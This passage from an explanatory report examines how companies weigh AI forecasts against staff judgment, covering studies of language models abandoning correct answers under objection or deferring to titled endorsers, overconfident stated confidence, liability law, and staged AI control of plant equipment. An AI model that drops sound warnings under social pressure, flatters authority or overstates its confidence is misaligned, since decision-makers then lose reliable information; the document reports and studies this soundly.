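Other tests of small models are less encouraging. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models abandoned more than 40% of their right answers under pressure and corrected at most 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that objections without any content made models abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. Model size may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the smallest models were three to five times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are still small by commercial standards, did both at about the same rate.

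The head of operations does more than ask whether the AI is sure, and a fuller objection may be harder for a model to resist. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, the models showed little tendency to drop an answer when the user objected, but every version after that training showed the tendency. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

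A wrong suggestion does more damage when it comes with reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting wrong suggestions. Those accompanied by a justification that a model had written when it previously got the same exercise wrong cut average performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two.

The rank of the person advising an AI also affects its answers. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions, stating which answer a person with a given title favored. On medical questions, a small DeepSeek reasoning model was right 54% of the time without any endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers when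 the physician endorsed them.

Deferring to experts can make a model more accurate. When the physician endorsed the right answer, the model's accuracy rose by 38 points, so the endorsements would help on average if the physician were right at least about half the time. But if the model has already deferred to the expert, an executive who adds its answer to the expert's opinion counts that opinion twice.

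The repair example shows the harm this could do. Suppose a language model has the error rates of the AI in the example, but withdraws 70% of its warnings when the head of operations objects, whether or not the machine is sound. It withdraws 79 of the 113 disputed warnings. The executive sees that the AI and the head of operations now agree, and decides to wait. But 28% of those 79 machines will still fail, the same share as among all the disputed warnings, because the withdrawals add no information beyond the objection. A withdrawal is informative only if the model is more likely to withdraw false alarms than correct warnings. An executive can avoid the problem by getting the model's forecast before it receives the objection, and by not telling it who disagrees.

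### How sure is it, and what did it leave out?

A language model can also output a probability directly, which the executive could compare with the 20% threshold. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that events to which it assigns a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01, so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

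Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, so a newer model is not necessarily better.

Later results also differ between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers. In the main test, these answers averaged 98.5% stated confidence but were right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

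A gap of that size would matter in the repair case. If a model is 98.5% sure a machine will last, and such forecasts are right that often, the average loss from waiting is $150,000. If they are right only 83% of the time, the average loss is $1.7 million, nearly enough to justify refurbishing. Calibration on factual questions may not carry over to forecasts about machines, so a company would have to check the model's calibration on its own equipment.

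Overconfidence can be much worse on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only about 10% of the problems. Choosing problems this way widens the gap, because a model is more likely to choose problems where it overestimates its chances. A company would have the same problem if it asked a model to choose the repairs it was most confident about.

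*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the answers of newer flagship models fit their stated confidence better than those of models from before 2025. This makes the newer models more self-consistent, but a model can still be consistently wrong.

Some calibration scores are also easy to misread, because a model can score well even if its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Saadat and Nemzer add a model's stated confidence when it is right and subtract it when it is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got the best total, 13,795 points, with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, and they conclude that its confidence is well aligned with its accuracy. With the same answers, it would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100% confidence every time.

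A confident forecast may also rest on incomplete work. If a model can't open the latest inspection report and its output doesn't disclose this, the executive will treat the forecast as a rebuttal to the head of operations, even though it leaves out the inspection.

A company can measure a language model's error rates by testing it on past machines without revealing what happened to them. Suppose 20 of 200 machines failed, and the model flags 16 of the failures and 18 of the sound machines. These results match the 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate in the repair example, but with so few failures the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Across that range, the chance of failure after a warning and a clearance would be between 22% and 31%, so the company should still refurbish. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would lower the chance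 of failure to between 20% and 21%, almost exactly at the threshold.

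## Who answers for the loss?

Even a company that has measured its AI's error rates will sometimes lose money by siding with the AI when the employee is right, or with the employee when the AI is right. The person blamed, the party legally liable and the party that pays may all be different. After a breakdown, the head of operations may lose a reputation built over 20 years, the courts may hold no one liable, and the shareholders may bear the cost.

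In the repair example, with its fictional costs, the executive could follow the AI and spend $2 million on a refurbishment, and the mechanics could then find that the old parts were sound. Or the executive could follow the head of operations and wait, and the machine could fail as the AI predicted, at a cost of $10 million. The second mistake is much easier to see, since a needless refurbishment looks prudent unless somebody examines the old parts. An executive who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refurbish, whoever recommends it.

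In Siemens's 2019 survey, 72% of respondents called liability risks a major or moderate barrier to using AI. In industry and manufacturing the figure was 80%, tying liability with cybersecurity as the sector's top barrier. Across the whole sample, though, liability ranked joint seventh of 11 barriers, each of which was cited by between 66% and 76% of respondents. Respondents expected the figures for liability to fall to 38% overall and 40% in industry and manufacturing by 2022.

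These figures cover every kind of liability, including liability for injuries. In the same survey, 44% expected that within five years AI would control machines that could injure or kill someone, so many respondents may have been thinking of accidents rather than money wasted on repairs.

### Is it safer to follow the AI?

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether advice reduces punishment for selfish choices. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, which were worth real money, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by another person, that recommended one of the two options. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the decision-makers and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

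Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice and 6.12, about 40% more, when the decision-maker had ignored generous advice. Evaluators held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person, but the source of the advice made no detectable difference to the punishment.

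An executive who misjudges a machine is mistaken rather than selfish, unlike the people in this experiment. Research on medical negligence is closer to the refurbishment dispute because it concerns professionals who tried to get a decision right. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine deciding a lawsuit about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The physician had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and had either followed or rejected the hospital AI's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

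| Dose given | The AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and harm, every group rated the physician as more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose. Four of the six differences are statistically significant. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Every group gave its lowest ratings to physicians who departed from standard care against the AI's advice.

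When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, however, participants judged physicians about the same whether they accepted or rejected the advice. This suggests that judgments of a factory executive would also depend on whether the AI agrees with normal practice. If the AI and the manufacturer's manual both call for the refurbishment, an executive who refuses it has the weakest defense. If the AI recommends the work years ahead of the usual schedule, either choice may look reasonable.

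Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study with more than 1,300 participants, which suggested that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned that radiologists could be worse off in that case than if they had used no AI. By the same logic, a company that installs a forecasting model creates a record of warnings that will make some of its later decisions look careless.

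Penn State's *how ai integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes earlier work in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. They also judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. Similarly, in the repair example, a board may forgive the executive for waiting if it learns that most of the disputed warnings were false alarms, even though refurbishing was the better bet.

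An executive who waits has rejected the AI's advice but followed that of the head of operations, an experienced colleague who inspected the machine. Leib and colleagues found that following a person's advice reduces punishment as much as following an AI's, so the colleague's support should help. It is unknown whether this fully offsets ignoring the AI's warning, because the decision-makers in all these experiments had only one adviser.

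### Do managers use AI as cover?

If managers can shift blame onto an AI, they should be most willing to delegate their most unpleasant decisions to it. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested this idea in *Blame the Machine?* with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany. Participants played a chief information officer who had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. Half learned that the company would promote the best engineers, and the other half learned that it would dismiss the worst. They could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about equally accurate.

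Only 23% chose the algorithm. The share was 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm perform beforehand had a larger effect, reducing its use from 30% to 15%, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted.

This is weak evidence that managers don't use AI to deflect blame. With a sample of this size, the researchers could have reliably detected only a gap of about 14 points or more between dismissals and promotions. The engineers were also fictional, so no one lost a job and the participants couldn't be held responsible. A manager who has to face the colleagues they dismissed may want to be able to blame an algorithm.

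People who want to share responsibility may prefer a human adviser. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) found that participants saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, which made them more likely to prefer a person. Leib and colleagues cite similar evidence from Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, that experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. An executive who wants someone else to share the blame might therefore side with the head of operations over software, which can't be blamed in the same way.

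Closed-loop control may shield an executive from blame better than an AI recommendation would. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2022 laboratory study, found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Leib and colleagues found no such difference between machine and human advice when the decision-maker kept the final choice. The two results are compatible if people excuse someone who let the machine decide but not someone who heard its advice and then acted, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

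### The moral crumple zone

If the executive escapes blame, someone lower down may get it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

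One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practiced. Much of the public discussion was about the serious mistakes they made. Elish accepts that they made them, but argues that the automation had helped to create the situation by doing nearly all the flying until it disconnected.

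In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a single operator aboard killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticized the company's safety culture. The driver was clearly at fault, but the arrangement was also at fault because it required someone to watch an automated car for hours and react within seconds.

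The head of operations in the refurbishment dispute doesn't fit this description well. They inspected the machine, gave firm advice and persuaded the executive, so it's fair that they bear some responsibility for the breakdown. A better example is a control-room operator on a night shift who sees that the AI has raised a furnace's temperature, has two minutes to understand why, and needs a supervisor's permission to reverse the change. If the furnace is damaged, the log will contain the operator's name, but possibly not that of the person who decided a year earlier that one operator could watch 12 furnaces.

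### Directors' duties in Delaware

Courts in Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are incorporated, look more at how directors made a decision than at its result. The duty of care requires directors to learn the important information reasonably available to them before they decide. Courts find a breach only if the directors were grossly negligent, which is much worse than making an ordinary mistake.

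The business judgment rule also protects directors. Courts presume under this rule that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision was good for the company. A shareholder who can't overcome that presumption will almost always lose, however much money the decision cost. In both refurbishment cases, a board that questioned the two sides and had no conflict of interest would therefore be fairly safe.

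In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court denied the protection to Trans Union's directors, finding them grossly negligent. They had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive and without reading the agreement. A board that approved a huge repair program because of a single number on a slide would be taking a similar risk, whether the number came from an AI or an engineer.

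Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. It covers advice from any other person whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert, provided the company chose that person with reasonable care.

An AI fits awkwardly into this list because it isn't an officer, an employee or, legally, a person. A lawyer could argue that its forecast is one of the company's records, but a board would be unwise to depend on that argument. It would be safer to have an engineer examine the forecast and submit a report on it. The board can then rely on the engineer, as long as the engineer has done more than copy out the result. In *Van Gorkom* the directors claimed to have relied on the chief executive's presentation, and the court rejected this claim partly because he didn't know the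 essential terms either.

This gives the head of operations an advantage over the AI. Directors who follow the inspection are relying on an employee's report, which the statute expressly protects, while directors who follow the AI alone may have only the general presumption in their favor. This legal incentive is the reverse of the one in the medical experiments, where rejecting the AI looked worse. It's mild, because directors who knew about the AI's warning would still have to show that they considered it. Good faith also matters, so someone who relies on AI output they doubt, as Charter found executives do more often than workers, would struggle to claim this protection.

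The executive in the dispute may have less protection than the board. Section 141(e) applies to directors, but many executives are only officers, who owe the company the same duty of care. Since 2022, a Delaware company's charter can protect senior officers from paying damages to shareholders for carelessness. That protection doesn't cover claims by the company itself, or by shareholders on its behalf, and a claim over a $10 million breakdown would normally be one of these. Most companies would rather dismiss the executive than sue, since few executives could repay that much.

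### What European law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

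Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for business, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses.

The company in the refurbishment dispute could therefore recover nothing under the directive in either case. In the first, its loss is a repair bill. In the second, the AI was right, so there was no defect, and the broken machine is business property anyway. If the AI had instead missed the failure and a flying part had injured a worker, the worker might have a claim against the AI's developer, subject to national rules on workplace accidents. The company would still bear the cost of the lost production.

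The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies that use a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

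A model that only forecasts repair dates for a factory's machines will often fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. It's more likely to fall inside if it is a safety component, for instance in machinery or in the supply of electricity, gas or water. Systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss are generally high-risk. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company has to check the current schedule for its type of system.

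The Act's fines go to public authorities and don't compensate a company that followed bad advice. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based damages claims easier to win, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A business that loses money because of an AI's forecast must therefore rely mainly on its contract with the vendor, and sometimes on national negligence law.

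### What vendors and insurers will pay

Contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. They also tend to exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and to state that the customer is responsible for decisions based on the output. If the forecasting model costs $200,000 a year, a customer under such a cap could recover at most a tenth of the cost of a needless $2 million refurbishment. To recover even that much, the customer would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and a model with an advertised false-alarm rate of 10% is working as described when it raises a false alarm.

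Vendors have good reason to cap their liability. Suppose each customer has a 2% chance per year of losing $10 million because of the model. A vendor that accepted full liability would need an average of another $200,000 a year from each customer, doubling the price. It would also need enough capital to survive a year with several claims. A large customer may still negotiate a higher cap, and courts in many countries won't enforce a cap if the vendor's wrongdoing was deliberate.

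In the second case, the company has no claim against the vendor, because the model's warning was correct. A company is therefore least able to pass its losses on to its AI vendor when it has rejected good advice.

Insurance might cover part of the loss from the breakdown. Policies for equipment failure can pay for sudden damage and lost production, but they commonly exclude gradual wear. The AI's warning could hurt the company's claim, since the insurer may cite it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. No ordinary policy pays for planned work that turns out to have been unnecessary, so in the first case the company would bear the loss itself.

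Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A chatbot that advises a factory to wait would count as generative AI, but a forecasting model trained on sensor data normally wouldn't. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that include directors' and officers' insurance. An executive sued over either case could therefore lose cover. Other insurers sell protection against AI performing worse than promised, which Munich Re has offered since 2018.

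A company has to read its vendor contract and its insurance policies together. If the contract makes the customer responsible for every decision and the insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the shareholders will pay for nearly any large loss.

### Who has decided in advance?

Many companies seem to leave these questions until something goes wrong. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 75% of organizations had an AI failure in the past year and that only 38% have an AI governance program. If both figures describe the same organizations, at least 37% (75% minus 38%) had a failure and have no program. Mills's *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (2026) reports that 47% of businesses in BSI's October 2026 poll had a formal process for managing AI incidents.

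BSI sells training and certification in AI management, so it benefits if companies worry about their AI governance. "AI failure" could also mean anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to a ruined production run. The figures suggest that failures are common, but they are little help in estimating how much money companies lose.

*AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organization had changed its AI governance policy in response. Nearly half of all the executives (0.8 × 0.6 = 48%) therefore reported such an incident but no policy change, though some of their organizations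 may already have had good policies. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) reports that IBM's research also found UK businesses split on where responsibility for AI lies.

### Must a human always sign off?

A common answer is that a named person should approve every important decision an AI recommends, and there are good reasons for such a rule. A company can question, retrain or dismiss a person, and a court can hold one liable. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely on people. In the model by Athey and colleagues, employees also investigate more carefully when the final decision is theirs. The public seems to want people in charge as well. Security Today's *Americans Oppose Replacing Corporate Leaders With AI* reports that most of the 2,180 US adults in a survey opposed replacing top executives with AI, and links this to a desire for someone who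 can be held responsible. But the survey was about who should run a company, and people may care much less about who approves a pump repair.

The main objection follows from Elish's argument. If the person signing off lacks the time to check or the power to refuse, the AI still makes the decision, but that person takes the blame.

An invented example shows how much time matters. An AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 50 are wrong, and each wrong one costs $20,000 if followed. Blocking a correct recommendation costs $10,000, and a reviewer costs $100 an hour.

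| Time per recommendation | Wrong ones blocked | Correct ones blocked | Cost of reviewer's time | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 | 20 | $100,000 | $300,000 gain |
| One minute | 3 | 10 | About $1,700 | About $42,000 loss |

The hurried reviewer costs very little but leaves the company worse off than having no reviewer. That reviewer also signed off on 47 expensive mistakes. If managers check only whether somebody signed, the two reviewers look equally good.

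Courts may have trouble telling when a procedure exists only to limit liability. In a later study, the researchers whose work Penn State describes compared two ways of reading a scan with an AI's help. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. A second reading may well catch more tumors, and jurors are right to value care. But a procedure can also protect the person who follows it without having helped the patient, so a company might adopt it for that protection alone.

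The AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring overseers of high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. Companies could sensibly apply the same test to decisions outside the Act. The executive in the refurbishment dispute easily passes because they had the time and power to check. It is fair to hold that executive responsible for a careless choice, but not for a reasonable one that turned out badly. The night-shift operator fails the test, so responsibility should lie with whoever switched on closed-loop control and set its limits.

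For decisions between these extremes, the company can look at how often the reviewer rejects recommendations. It can also add a few recommendations to the queue that it knows are wrong. A reviewer who approves all of these isn't checking, and the company should either give the reviewer more time or stop asking for the signature.

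## How do industrial companies divide authority between AI and staff?

Industrial companies that give AI authority usually do it in stages. The AI first runs in shadow mode, then advises the staff, then prepares actions for a person to approve, and finally controls equipment directly within limits set by engineers. Many systems never move past an early stage, because a company gains little from letting a model order a $2 million refurbishment without approval. The best-documented cases of direct control involve valves and cooling equipment, whose settings change many times a day and are easy to reverse.

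### From shadow mode to closed-loop control

In shadow mode, the AI's output only goes into a log, so nobody needs the power to stop it. The log should contain each forecast, the data behind it, what the staff decided and what happened next. Before moving to the next stage, the company needs a record long enough to tell skill from luck, which can take months if the AI's advantage is small.

Shadow mode, in which a model runs but nobody acts on its output, works better for testing forecasts than recommended settings. If the model predicts that a pump will fail, the company can see whether it does. The company can't observe what an unused valve setting would have done, but engineers can test such settings in a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a cooling model in a simulator because learning on live equipment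 risked unsafe temperatures.

Once the AI starts giving advice, the engineer who receives it can ignore it. The log should then also record whether staff followed each recommendation and, if not, why. The company can move to the next stage if following the advice leads to better results than ignoring it in comparable cases.

At the approval stage, the AI prepares a work order or a new setting, and a person must accept it before it takes effect. The log should record who accepted it and how long they took. The case for dropping approval is strong if reviewers catch planted errors but find almost nothing wrong with the real proposals.

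In closed-loop control, the AI acts first and staff can only intervene afterward. The most detailed official advice on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

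CISA advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI's performance or safety falls below a set threshold, control should return to a non-AI system. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, and vendor contracts should let operators disable AI features. CISA also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

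CISA recommends testing an AI on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. But even a long trial reveals little about rare failures. If a trial ends without a dangerous failure, a standard approximation gives the highest rate of failure that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ length of the trial

A plant that goes a year without a dangerous failure could still average up to three a year. To show that such failures happen less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 years without one, or three years at each of ten similar plants. These figures assume that failures are independent and equally likely at any time. A company will know whether its AI saves money long before it knows whether the AI is safe, so it needs limits that hold whatever the AI does.

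There is some evidence that such limits work. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling system that corrected the AI's unsafe actions before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that only penalized unsafe actions during training. The safer system had also learned by imitating existing controls, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. CISA's guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how much each recommendation helps.

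### Two valves at a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber. The plant's automatic controls couldn't manage two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand, balancing the liquid level, product quality and energy use.

The automation company Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement learning AI, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI first practiced on a simulator. Operators then typed its recommended valve settings into the control system themselves, which let them check its choices before it had direct control. In January 2022, the AI controlled the valves itself for 35 days.

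The AI controls only two valves and works within 5% of the target liquid level, a range that the plant's staff hope to reduce to about 2%. The plant has separate safety equipment, and operators can switch the AI off and return to normal operation.

During the 35 days, however, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. They were technically able to stop it but evidently weren't sure they had the authority. A plant can fix this by telling operators in advance that they may stop the AI without permission and won't be blamed if stopping it turns out to have been unnecessary.

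Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower under AI control than under manual control, with no problems in almost a year of testing. The figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. It also comes from the company that sells the AI and compares two periods, so other changes at the plant could have contributed to the reduction.

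Yokogawa's two accounts differ on how well the AI worked after maintenance. In 2023, Yokogawa announced that the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version started after the shutdown in early 2022. Other plants would be wise to retest a model after maintenance. CISA also warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate.

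ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, and Yokogawa's later, undated account describes it as a routine part of operations. Staff had wanted to automate these valves for years, and one pointed out that a person can't operate both at the same time. The case is good evidence that experienced operators will hand over a tedious task, but much weaker evidence that they would accept being overruled on a judgment they considered their own.

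### Cooling Google's data centers

Google first used an AI to advise data center operators on cooling. The operators learned from it but found its recommendations too much work to carry out, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Google then let the AI change the cooling settings itself.

The new system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy. That makes 288 decisions a day, and a person who spent one minute approving each would need nearly five hours. Human approval is therefore impractical for this kind of control, though it is practical for a few large repairs a year.

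Google used eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions it had little confidence in, and the rest had to pass a check against limits set by the operators and another by the local control system. Operators could switch smoothly from AI mode to conventional rules at any time. Google also deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings.

Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control started and about 30% below it nine months later. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that the algorithms were still adjusting Google's cooling, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the system is in use across Google's data centers.

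The magazine cites a 40% reduction in cooling energy from 2016, when the AI was still giving advice. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) gives the figure as "up to" 40%, and warns that such results aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. The magazine also calls the system reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify it that way without a public primary source, and relies instead on live experiments in two commercial buildings. Google's experience is good evidence for closed-loop control, but not necessarily for the type of AI used at Yokkaichi.

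*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditions of a newer experiment more fully. The researchers let an AI control the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in a large commercial data center. They trained it on the site's past operating data because they considered simulators too unrealistic. The AI saved 14–21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments without violating any safety limit. Cooling typically takes 30–40% of a large data center's energy, so this saving would cut the total by roughly 4–8%. By the formula above, 2,000 hours without a violation is still compatible with a rate of about one a month.

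Even pioneers of direct AI control still offer systems that advise staff. Jim Gao, who helped develop Google's system, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI for industrial cooling. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists a September 2026 agreement under which Aligned Data Centers uses Phaidra's AI to give operators insights, and a project from March in which AI agents manage liquid cooling.

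### Did the 2019 forecasts come true?

In Siemens's 2019 survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to autonomously control some of their organization's high-value assets within five years (by September 2024), and 44% expected it to control machines that could injure or kill someone.

Comparable companies have not been surveyed on the same question since, but the available evidence suggests that the 54% was too optimistic. Yokogawa called the ENEOS Materials agreement the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, and by then three and a half of the five years had passed. Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most data centers still used conventional, hand-tuned controllers.

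Willingness is limited too. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025) found that most operators would let AI analyze sensor data but not control equipment. GIXtools' *Data center survey* gives the detailed results:

| Task | Operators who would let AI make the decisions |
|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% |
| Controlling equipment | 35% |
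| Changing configurations | 14% |

Data centers should suit AI control, because they have plenty of sensors and Google is known to have used it successfully in its own. If only 35% of data center operators would allow it in 2025, it seems unlikely that over half of industrial companies were already using it in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because a company needs only one AI-controlled asset to meet the forecast, even if many of its managers object to AI control in general.

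Operators' trust in AI doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Techstrong IT's *Survey* reports that operators in 2026 again trusted AI much less with autonomous control than with predictive maintenance. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who saw a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell from 51% to 40% in a year. The institute thinks operators are reacting to reports of AI errors in other businesses. It adds that companies with successful projects often keep the results private for competitive reasons, so public cases may understate how common AI control is.

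The 44% forecast is harder to judge because Siemens's report doesn't specify whose machines the forecast covers. If any company's machines count, it had already come true before the survey, as the fatal Uber crash in 2018 showed. If respondents meant their own factories, the evidence on high-value assets suggests it was also too optimistic.

### Why staff don't act on recommendations

An AI that only advises has no effect unless someone acts on its recommendations. For *The Trust Architecture of Industrial AI*, Infinite Uptime asked 68 people in industrial operations why AI recommendations aren't carried out. The company, which is not connected with Uptime Institute, sells AI that recommends maintenance and other actions, so it benefits if customers blame their own organizations rather than the product.

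| Barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Workforce adoption and change management | 60% |
| Conflicts with production priorities | 46% |
| Low trust in the recommendations | 40% |
| Recommendations that staff can't act on | 38% |
| No clear owner for carrying them out | 26% |

With so few respondents, each figure would have a margin of error of 10 to 12 points even in a random sample, so the order of the middle three could easily be due to chance. The survey also can't establish that the unused recommendations were technically sound, as Infinite Uptime describes them. Staff may have good reason to distrust a recommendation, and if they can't act on it, that is at least partly the AI's failure. For example, "Replace the bearing soon" is little use to a planner who needs to know whether the work can wait for the next scheduled stop.

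Conflict with production is the barrier that most resembles the refurbishment dispute, in which the head of operations objects partly because the work would delay orders. Managers who earn bonuses for output while another department pays for breakdowns have a reason to reject even a forecast they believe. Charging the cost of breakdowns to the managers' own budget might change this, but a more accurate model wouldn't.

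When staff ignore AI recommendations, the company also gets less evidence about whether the advice works, and staff get no new reason to trust it. In 2019, 76% of respondents to the Siemens survey called resistance to change a major or moderate barrier to AI, but only 33% expected it to be one by 2022. Infinite Uptime's 60% figure suggests that the problem has lasted longer than they expected, though Infinite Uptime asked different people a different question.

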